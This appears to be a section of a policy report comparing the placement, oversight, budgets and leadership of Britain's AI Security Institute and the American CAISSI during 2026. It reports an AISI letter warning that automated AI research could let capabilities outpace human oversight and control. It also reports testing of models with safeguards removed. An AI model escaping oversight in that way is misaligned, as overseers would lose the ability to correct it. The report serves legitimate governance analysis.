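Accounts of the July changes differ on whether the AI Taskforce runs AISI. The official announcements treat them as two bodies in the same office. The Cabinet Office lists strategy and public sector adoption among the Taskforce's duties, and says separately that responsibility for "the existing AI Security Institute" will move to the OPMC. If the Taskforce were going to run AISI, the Cabinet Office would probably have said so in its press release about the Taskforce.

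A staffing change in September also suggests that neither AISI nor the Taskforce is merely a branch of the other. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) describes Leung's two new positions, vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the Taskforce, as separate roles. For personal reasons, she left her full-time jobs as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI at the end of September. She also took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

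While AISI was still in DSIT, Leung worked for both AISI and the prime minister, which gave AISI unusually direct access to Downing Street. Her two new jobs connect AISI to the Taskforce instead. The government promised to appoint another prime ministerial adviser but didn't name one. If the new adviser has no connection with AISI, the formal reporting line will matter more than it did when Leung held both posts.

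AISI's website does not settle the question. In late November, four months after Burnham announced DSIT's closure, the site's footer still described AISI as part of that ministry.

AISI and the Taskforce seem to share an office, an adviser and probably a minister, with neither in charge of the other. The announcements don't identify who manages AISI's directors or who approves its reports. Those details could matter a lot because the Taskforce wants ministries to use more AI, which gives it an interest in how AISI words a finding that a model ministries plan to buy is unsafe. As a separate body, the Taskforce can't order AISI to rewrite the report, but Narayan, who leads the Taskforce and speaks for the government on AISI's work, is in a better position to ask for changes.

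The move also left AISI dependent on companies for access to their models. When the Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the report with Burnham in the Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. Unlike a junior official, a prime minister can telephone a company's chief executive, but Burnham had no obvious legal means of making Anthropic provide access.

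### The central AI risk team

AISI isn't the only team that studies AI risk for the whole of government. DSIT also had a Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF). It prepares common scenarios for high-level AI risks and maps their causes, so that officials elsewhere can treat a cause rather than just its symptoms. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), a government guide for people who build, buy or run AI products, describes this work. (The guide calls the team the Central AI Risk Toolkit Team, which doesn't fit the initials.)

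CAIRF relies on what departments tell it. GDS encourages each department to keep a central log of its AI risks and share it with GDS and CAIRF. The logs should show which risks would benefit most from further work on their causes and remedies. Suppose six departments each notice that an AI tool leaves important details out of its summaries of letters from the public. Each might treat this as a local fault. With all six logs, CAIRF could check for a shared cause, such as the same underlying model or staff no longer reading the original letters, and one remedy might then work for all six departments.

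Under the guide, teams score each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, then multiply the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a probability below 5 per cent, while 5 means above 80 per cent. A highly unlikely catastrophe therefore scores 5 (1 × 5), the same as a trivial nuisance that is almost certain (5 × 1). A fault with middling likelihood and impact scores 9 (3 × 3), so it ranks above the catastrophe. Departments can give some risks extra weight, but by default a log sorted by score will place rare disasters well down the list.

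That's reasonable for managing an ordinary software project, but it's a poor way to find the risks AISI studies, many of which are unlikely in any given year but very harmful if they happen. The logs would be most useful alongside AISI's tests. If AISI reported that a model was easy to hijack, the logs could help show which departments rely on it. But GDS only encourages departments to share their logs, and a department with an embarrassing problem may prefer not to.

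It is unclear which department has hosted CAIRF since July, so officials who want to share a log first have to find out. The guide came out on 8 September, seven weeks after Burnham announced DSIT's closure, and still placed CAIRF in DSIT. The government's July fact sheet doesn't mention the team. CAIRF may have moved to the Cabinet Office with AI strategy. If so, a department that follows the guidance now sends the same log to teams under two different ministers. CAIRF may equally have moved to DCMS with GDS.

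### The letter of 29 November

The new arrangement had its first big public test when the AI Security Institute (2026) sent Burnham a four-page letter, dated 29 November, warning of the growing risks of AI. The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the letter. De Zoete had earlier advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street.

The letter was mainly about AI companies using AI to build their next models. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, explains how this works. AI agents already write code, repair research software and run experiments, while people set the priorities and judge the results. Better models can do more of this research, which in turn produces better models. Researchers would call the process recursive self-improvement if it no longer needed people.

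De Zoete and Burnikell judged that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They also found significant limitations in current safety techniques and no reliable evidence that these would be adequate for much more capable systems. UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, citing Politico, reports their view that signs of recursive self-improvement may appear only after it has begun. If so, a government that waits for clear proof will probably act late.

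Overall, they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They were also highly uncertain whether AI could ever build more capable AI without human involvement. These are large qualifications, and the passages that Burnham quoted don't attach a probability to the main warning. Those passages would justify a minister in asking companies for better information, but they would be a much weaker basis for something like a ban on a particular kind of research.

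Inc. Russia reports some of the evidence, although its summary may mix the letter with the primer. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26 per cent of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. At OpenAI, an average researcher oversaw agents that did almost six days' work each day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. Neither company's figures show that AI can already work without people. AISI hadn't measured most of this itself, and according to Inc. Russia it acknowledged that many of the numbers came from the developers' internal estimates.

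Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow the trend, as could models' continuing difficulty with interpreting ambiguous results. But AI could cause trouble without completely replacing researchers. If agents write more code than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check it, and any error those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

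Secrecy makes this harder to assess from outside. According to Inc. Russia, companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Testing one finished model also wouldn't show how much of a company's research AI now does. AISI needs the company's records for that, and its move to the Cabinet Office didn't give it the power to demand them.

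### From the letter to a cabinet committee

On Monday 30 November, Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other committees. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* shows that he included the authors' uncertainty. His office was less careful in its press release that afternoon. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) quotes him as warning that the world "is approaching a dangerous tipping point" but omits the words "highly uncertain".

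Readers could check the difference because the government published the letter about ten minutes after the press release. AISI also posted it on its own website, as de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). According to his office, Burnham had asked AISI to publish it. This was good for openness, but it shows little about how much control AISI has over its publications, because a prime minister who wants MPs to take a warning seriously has good reason to release it. A better test would be whether AISI could publish a letter that criticised his own AI programme.

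Burnham announced an AI cabinet committee at the same hearing and said he would chair it. A cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can settle policy on behalf of the whole cabinet. According to the press release, this one will aim to seize the opportunities of AI and manage it safely. The release didn't list the members, but if the ministers for health, defence and DCMS join, AISI will have a way to reach departments that don't report to the Cabinet Office.

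Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to AI companies, and promised that it would publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, AISI planned voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, managing risk, and being open about automated research. This work gives a unit that mostly tests models a larger role in diplomacy. Its staff will have to write standards that other governments and the companies can accept, which may make them more cautious about criticising either.

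AISI can clearly get a warning to the prime minister. Burnham read the letter within a day of its date, repeated its main conclusion in public, and gave its authors further tasks. It's harder to tell whether this happened because AISI is in the Cabinet Office.

### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

Late on Thursday 26 November, three days before the date on AISI's letter, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an intrusion into its systems. DWP pays benefits and state pensions to millions of people. By Friday morning it had announced in *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services* (2026) that it had taken some services offline as a precaution. On Saturday it confirmed that the attack was deliberate, according to Gulf News' *UK pensions department confirms cyber attack*. Regular payments continued. DWP later reported that it had restored the online platform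 for Universal Credit, a major benefit, and had found no evidence that customers' data had been lost.

Burnham told MPs that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an attack "enabled using AI tools". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* noted that this was an inference from how the attackers behaved, and that investigators hadn't yet established who was responsible. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Any prime minister would have been thinking about AI that weekend, regardless of which department housed AISI.

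On the Saturday, Burnham also spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and asked both how worried they were about the pace of progress. The Bank of England had warned about frontier models the week before. AISI's letter may have changed Burnham's mind, or it may have given him authoritative support for a view he already held.

He ordered an investigation into the attack on DWP and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, and promised an amendment on whether new cyber security rules should cover government services. Those measures were clearly a response to the attack. His call for an international agreement to keep humans in control of AI is much closer to the subject of AISI's letter. The cabinet committee may have been a response to the attack or the letter, or may have been planned before both.

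The attack probably had little influence on the letter's contents. AISI published a long technical primer the day after the date on the letter, and its staff probably started work on it before the attack. But it isn't clear whether the directors wrote to Burnham on their own initiative or his office asked for a letter to use at the hearing. If they wrote unprompted, they showed that AISI could put a subject on the prime minister's agenda. If his office asked, the episode mainly shows that he wanted AISI's advice. Only the first kind of access would help with a risk that Downing Street hadn't yet noticed.

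April 2026 gives a rough comparison, since AISI was still in DSIT. Kendall and Jarvis wrote to business leaders two days after AISI's Mythos Preview tests, so AISI's results could reach ministers quickly from a technology ministry too. The November warning had a more senior reader and drew a broader response, but it was also a broader warning, and a government department had just been attacked.

Burnham offered another explanation. He told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister who attends cabinet, and that he was now extremely relieved to have done so. He credited Narayan with greatly improving his colleagues' understanding of AI over a few months. But Burnham could have let Narayan attend cabinet and still left AISI in an ordinary department.

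## The American unit between the Commerce Department, the security agencies and the White House

The American unit, CAISSI, is still formally part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where the Commerce Department set it up in 2023. Like Britain's AISI, it has moved closer to the head of government, but only informally. Most of the evidence for this comes from officials who spoke anonymously, whereas Britain announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office in a public fact sheet.

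### A testing unit inside a measurement agency

NIST develops measurement methods that companies and laboratories use to check their own products. It isn't a regulator. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute at his direction the following month, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026).

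NIST was a sensible choice for the job. In 2023 nobody had a reliable way to tell whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon, and NIST's staff had experience developing tests. They were also used to working with industry, since most American technical standards are voluntary and companies help to write them. Because NIST already existed, the Commerce Department didn't have to wait for Congress.

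The unit had no statute of its own. It survived when Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, but the commerce secretary remained free to change its name and tasks.

Since NIST can't compel companies to cooperate, the unit relies on voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements didn't provide for public reporting on the tests or cover every frontier company. In May 2026 the unit announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with the safeguards reduced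 or removed, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone bypassed them.

A company that signs gets expert testing and a main point of contact in government. If a company refuses, NIST can't demand the model, delay its release or order a repair. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and then prescribe national standards. NIST can't take that last step. The Congressional Research Service says the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. NIST could not have ordered that suspension.

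A measurement agency can still do a lot without legal powers, because the methods are immature. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older tests check only whether the agent booked the right flight, so they would miss one that searched someone else's email for a passport number on the way. A better method would help every company and government that tests agents, and in principle NIST could publish one without anyone's permission.

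### Two changes of name

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the unit the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and gave it a new task list. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards".

The unit continued testing after this change, but its emphasis shifted. The U.S. Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. That wording suits dangers that testers can reproduce in a laboratory, like a model breaking into a network, better than it suits loss of control, where the worst cases may not be demonstrable until they happen.

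The unit also had to study the AI systems of America's adversaries, look for back doors in them, and assess the state of international competition. Another new task was to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This is an odd job for a measurement agency, because a foreign regulator that wants to rely on one of the unit's tests now has to consider that the unit also argues against foreign regulation.

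The unit kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Observers had instead expected it to turn from safety to acceleration, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

The second change, to the unit's name, was much less substantive. *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order Trump signed on 29 September 2026, requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. By 12 October the press was calling the unit the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The order presumably prompted the new name, but the unit does not seem to have received a new list of tasks with it.

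The name could mislead people, because researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for machines far more capable than any human. Under the order, the term for now means the same as "artificial intelligence" in federal law, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). CAISSI therefore covers the same systems as before. The order also gave the president's science assistant until late November to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could adopt.

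### What Executive Order 14409 assigned, and to whom

The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 changed the unit's position more than the other two orders did. He had been due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but refused a few hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final version was weaker, letting the government see a model for up to 30 days rather than the 90 reportedly allowed in an earlier draft.

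The order's full text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), doesn't mention CAISI. It gives most of the work to the Treasury, the NSA (which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive systems) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks.

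| Task | Who has to do it | Part for the Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Directives to protect civilian federal systems; help for hospitals, banks and utilities | Homeland Security, through CISA | None |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | None |
| Classified tests of AI models' cyber capabilities | Treasury, War (through NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | Consulted, through NIST's director |
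| Threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Director of the NSA | Not on the list of those consulted |
| Voluntary access to models before release | Treasury, War (through NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) | Consulted, through NIST's director |

CISA's role is mostly defensive. It must issue binding directives to civilian agencies and help small organisations, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get better security tools, which can include the covered frontier models. The Treasury's clearinghouse is meant to keep organisations from scanning for the same flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and get the most urgent repairs out first. The Treasury is a surprising choice for this, since CISA already coordinated the repair of software flaws.

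Under the order, the NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science assistant, the director of CISA and others in the War Department. So NIST has a right to comment on the design of the tests but no stated right to comment on which models are covered.

While a new model is still in development, a company can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as power companies that want to find their own weaknesses first. The company and the government choose those partners together. The government's access period may end well before the public gets the model. The whole process is voluntary for the company.

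Under the order, the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments are to share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't specify who judges what is appropriate. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, thought this was up to the NSA's director. The more natural reading is that the director decides only the threshold and all three departments control the sharing. The difference may be small in practice, since the NSA would probably have a strong say over any classified result about cyber attacks. Neither reading gives the health department or the public a right to see any of the assessments.

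Even specialists have had trouble following the division of labour. The Congressional Research Service leaves the Treasury out of its list of those responsible for the classified tests, although the order names the Treasury first. It also warns in the same report that the roles and resources for technical work such as the tests remain unclear.

CAISI kept much of its work because the order did not mention that work. The order's classified tests cover only cyber capabilities, so biological and chemical weapons and loss of control stayed with CAISI. The unit also kept its agreements with companies and its taskforce of experts from other agencies. But cyber was the most urgent subject in June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and CAISI had become one of many advisers on it.

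Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. The agreements of May 2026 already allowed CAISI to test models in classified settings, and the NSA could have lent its experts to those tests. This weakens the obvious defence of the order, which is that the NSA knows much more about real attacks and can handle secrets, whereas Lutnick's task list had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations.

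Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum that told the NSA's AI Security Center, among others, to work with industry on the security of advanced AI. The NSA was therefore gaining its own relationships with the companies, which had less reason to treat CAISI as their main contact. But by October CAISI had some role in the framework for testing models before deployment, according to the broadcaster CNA, which didn't describe the role.

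### The halt in publication

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models while the government implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the Journal's report, Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was one of the officials behind the halt, and the unit would probably keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. The Journal's sources for all of this were unnamed. A White House spokeswoman told the newspaper only that Trump's AI agenda was a "whole-of-government effort".

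Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), on 26 June. His office made the letter public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), which shows that he cited the Journal's article as his source for the halt. His letter therefore isn't independent confirmation.

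Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical. He argued for publication mainly on the grounds of competition with China. CAISI had published security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which helped American businesses avoid unsafe products, and private testers could build on its research. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible", which would allow secrecy where a report might help attackers.

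The officials reportedly worried that models such as Mythos could assist with cyber attacks or biological weapons. A detailed report could show criminals which model to use and what to ask it. But a tester can publish its results without the dangerous details, as AISI had done in April with its report on Mythos Preview. Worry about misuse would justify editing CAISI's reports carefully, and perhaps some delays. It's harder to see how it justifies a halt that also covers reports on weaknesses in Chinese models that anyone can download.

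The halt seems to have lasted beyond the period it was meant to cover. The order's last deadlines fell on 1 August, but the Associated Press reported on 8 November that the unit had stopped publishing its research. The Associated Press dates the first questions from Congress to August, although Budd had written in June. The reports have visibly stopped, whatever officials told CAISI in private.

Related work continued under other names. On 27 July NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models in selected areas with data that NIST doesn't release (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Keeping the data unpublished prevents developers from training their models on the answers. It is unclear what part, if any, CAISSI has in this platform. In October Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was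 the company's first benchmark through its partnership with CAISSI (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). A benchmark gives other testers a tool but doesn't replace a government report on how a particular company's model performed.

### A year of temporary leaders

The unit had three heads in 2026. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and dropped him almost at once. Axios wrote that officials had reportedly pushed him out after four days, and the Associated Press described him as hired and then fired. Mitchell presented it as a change in the choice of director, and her outlet withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave the unit. His past work for Anthropic may have contributed, because earlier in the year the administration had designated the company a supply chain risk for refusing to let the Pentagon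 use its technology for "any lawful purpose".

Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, took over the same month. He resigned on 20 July. A Commerce official, unnamed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), claimed that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, but the department didn't call him an interim director when it announced the company agreements in May. The department's spokesperson didn't explain the circumstances to CyberScoop.

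Arvind Raman, who had been director of NIST for less than three weeks, then also became the unit's acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but the post was still vacant when the Associated Press reported on the unit in November, almost 16 weeks later.

The June order requires the departments to consult NIST's director about the classified tests. After 20 July that director, Raman, also ran CAISI, so the unit happened to have direct input for the last 12 days before the deadline. But Raman had a whole agency to run, and an acting head is poorly placed to resist a White House request, particularly if he wants the department to choose a permanent director he trusts.

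### Reports of a new reporting line

On 12 October the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. CNA, which relayed the report, attributes the plan to an unnamed White House official, who said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. An unnamed senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier (around April) to co-manage the unit.

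The Associated Press published its own account on 8 November. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said officials at the unit had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They didn't mention three people or a physical move. The White House didn't respond to the AP's specific questions about CAISSI.

The two reports seem to rely on different people, some inside the administration and some who had left it, so White House officials quite likely now direct at least part of the unit's work. The details are less certain. The reports could describe the same arrangement at different stages, or the move could have been scaled back to a request for informal reports.

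Budd's letter fits the claim about co-management. Four months before The Information's report, he addressed his request to Cairncross and Kratsios and only copied Lutnick, whose department hosts the unit. But the Journal had already named Cairncross as one of the officials behind the halt, so Budd may just have relied on the newspaper's account.

An informal change like this affects only some parts of the unit's placement. Its money still comes through NIST, and its staff are presumably still Commerce employees. But if a test showed that a popular American model could help someone make a nerve agent, it wouldn't be clear who could approve the report. Raman is formally in charge, but Kratsios and Cairncross may make the final decision. If the report were late, members of Congress could get a different explanation from each of them.

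### Better access or political control

Some people argue that the new arrangement could give the unit more prominence and perhaps more money by bringing it closer to Trump, the Associated Press reports. The unit receives $10 million a year, and in January 2026 Kratsios told a House committee that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The June order gives this view some support. NIST's director had only a limited right to comment on the NSA's threshold, but Cairncross and the president's science assistant, a title Kratsios also holds, were on the list for the final decision. If they brought CAISSI's results to that decision, the unit could have more influence on it than it could from the Commerce Department.

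Critics worry that the White House could alter or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy research group, wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, objects to treating model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, because he thinks this overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy*, published in June 2026, had already argued that cuts to agencies and openness to outside interests had undermined trust in the administration's oversight of AI.

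The critics have the better case so far, based on the public record. Cairncross is reportedly one of the two officials CAISSI's staff will answer to, and he reportedly helped stop its publications. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. An official who works for his staff would need some courage to bring him a bad test result and more courage to publish it.

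The timing also counts against the optimistic view. If the Commerce official's account is right, White House co-management began around April. Over the following months, the unit lost its intended director, the June order gave the lead on cyber testing to others, the unit's reports stopped and Fall resigned. This doesn't prove that co-management caused the trouble, since Mythos had made AI a higher priority in April and would probably have drawn in the security agencies anyway. Closer access may also have helped the unit through private briefings that outsiders can't see. But the unit made no visible gain in money, publications or legal standing in its first half-year under the two men.

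### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump added another body on 4 October, when he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force. According to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the force coordinates federal AI policy and reports to the president and his chief of staff. Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection and competition regulator; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office.

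The White House has released few details, so most accounts of the Force's charter come from the press. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among the members, with Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as outside participants. None of those named comes from the Commerce Department or NIST, although the Force may have other members.

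The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on the risks of AI, standards for advanced models, civil liberties and the possible harm from too much regulation. If the 120 days began in October, the report is due in February 2027. The charter reportedly also proposes a study of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Such a duty could help CAISSI a lot, because it otherwise depends on what companies choose to disclose.

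The conservative outlet RedState reported in *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) that the Force, at its first meeting in mid-October, asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three areas: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological and dual-use risks, and the control and accountability of models. The government's testers have worked on the first two for years, yet the administration gave the study to a council whose members, in the view of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), were chosen with a narrow focus on technology development. The announcement of those members named Kratsios and Sacks as co-chairs. Kratsios could easily ask CAISSI for its evidence, so the council may use the unit's tests without the public seeing them.

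Clayton's other immediate job is to implement the White House accord of 29 September. Six companies signed the one-page agreement, which commits them to internal controls and independent outside audits. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a shift from the government scrutiny of the June order to what Trump called "self-policing". Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asked what role remains for government testers if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems or hire outside evaluators.

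CAISSI could check the auditors. A company can limit what an auditor sees or stop hiring it, as the Associated Press notes, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. CAISSI doesn't depend on the companies for income. It could repeat a sample of the audits on the same models and compare the results. It would still need the companies' consent to get the models before release, and the comparison wouldn't have much effect unless other people saw it.

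### Bills that would put the unit into law

Representative Jay Obernolte has sponsored legislation to establish the unit in statute, and FedScoop reports that he thinks it needs close to $100 million a year. A statute could stop a commerce secretary from abolishing the unit unilaterally, and Congress could use it to require public reports and a permanent director. It would do less to prevent informal pressure. Kratsios or Cairncross could still call the director and ask for changes to a report, unless the law gave the director some protection against dismissal.

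Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Todd Young, a Republican, have revived a bill on AI standards that would create a programme of prize competitions and testbeds, which are shared facilities for trying out AI systems. The programme would fit NIST's traditional work well, but it has less to do with whether the government tests a dangerous model before release.

The American AI Security Act, introduced in the House on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, goes much further. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write rules for the most powerful models together with the Defense Department and the NSA. Developers would have to give the NSA each covered model before its first release, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to check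 whether the model had serious cyber capabilities or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could extend the review by another 30. A developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a reasonable argument for government testing, but it doesn't show that the NSA should do it. His bill would make the June order's division of work compulsory and extend it beyond cyber to the chemical and biological risks that the order had left with CAISSI. If Congress passed both this bill and Obernolte's, CAISSI would be permanent by law, but another agency would run the tests that determine whether a company can release its model.

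Neither outcome was close in November. Gottheimer and Lawler introduced their bill less than eight weeks before the sitting Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill hasn't passed by then, it lapses, and they would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which begins a few weeks before Clayton's report is due.

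## Budgets and staff compared

Britain planned to give AISI £60 million for the financial year that began in April 2026. For the American fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2026, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on its unit, now called CAISSI. AISI clearly has more money, but published comparisons range from almost six times CAISSI's budget to about eight times, and other figures in circulation would give ratios far outside that range.

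### Why published figures mislead

A budget figure can come from any stage of the budget process. In the United States, the president first sends Congress a request. Congress may then pass an authorisation, a law that permits spending up to a certain sum, but only an appropriation provides the money. A newspaper report of "$100 million for AI testing" could refer to any of these, or just to an amendment that one member of Congress wants.

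Even an appropriation can differ from what an agency spends in a year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows that Congress appropriated $51 million for all of the agency's AI work in 2025, but NIST committed only $38.2 million. For 2026 Congress appropriated $56 million, but NIST expected to commit $70 million because it could carry unspent money forward. Appropriations therefore grew by 10 per cent between the two years, while expected commitments for 2026 were 83 per cent higher than commitments in 2025.

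Congress appropriated "up to $10 million" for the unit, which is a ceiling, so NIST could legally have spent less. If Congress had written "at least $10 million", NIST could have spent more but not less. Most press reports omit "up to", which makes the funding sound more secure than it is.

Multi-year totals cause the largest errors. In May 2026 The Indian Express compared £360 million (about $480 million) of British government backing for AISI with the $10 million that the American unit would receive that year. The British figure covers several years (the article doesn't say which), so the 48-to-1 ratio between the two amounts overstates the difference in annual funding.

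The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives some of its money to outside researchers. Its first grant fund offered them up to £200,000 each, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, and AISI says it can mobilise a total of more than £15 million in grants. "Mobilise" may include money from partners, so we can't simply subtract £15 million from AISI's budget to find what it spends on its own work.

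AISI's budget does not cover all the computing it uses. AISI has priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, including the AI Research Resource, a set of British supercomputers. DSIT (2025) counted the Research Resource under UKRI, the national research funder, even though DSIT managed it. A unit that had to rent similar computers from a company would need a larger budget to do the same work.

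The host's overheads, such as AISI's building, payroll and lawyers, are harder to see. DSIT's 2026-27 budget included £368.8 million for core administrative costs, according to its memorandum to Parliament (DSIT, 2026), and some of that probably supported AISI. NIST also has central offices for staff, buildings and purchasing. If one host charges its unit for these services and the other provides them free, the two units' budgets aren't quite comparable.

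Press reports also sometimes give the wrong currency. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reported Britain's October funding package for Bloomberg, but an Indian newspaper's copy printed "euro" wherever the British government had announced pounds. The dollar conversion in the article's first sentence shows the error.

### Britain's £60 million a year

The taskforce that became AISI started with £100 million. This was start-up money rather than an annual budget, so the later figures don't represent a cut of a third or more.

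DSIT planned £66 million for AISI in 2025-26, less than half of one per cent of the ministry's £13.9 billion research budget. It allotted AISI £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30, a 9 per cent cut followed by flat funding. DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* gives the same four-year total of £240 million, but the "boost" in its title refers to the research budget as a whole. If inflation were 2 per cent a year, £60 million in 2029-30 would buy about what £56.5 million buys in 2026-27.

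These allocations are plans that ministers can change. Parliament votes on a few large totals for each ministry; DSIT's capital total for 2026-27, which includes research, was £15.2 billion. DSIT told Parliament that allocations within these totals might change during the year as ministers found new uses for spare money. A minister could therefore have moved £10 million out of AISI without a separate vote. The prime minister abolished DSIT in July 2026, after it had drawn up these plans, and the money presumably followed AISI to the Cabinet Office.

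The chancellor, John Healey, added to it in the October Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced "an additional £120 million investment" in AISI for testing, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* and The Straits Times reported the same sum. None of the three sources gave the years it covers, although the Treasury did give a period for the AI Economics Institute, which will get £23 million over the next three years.

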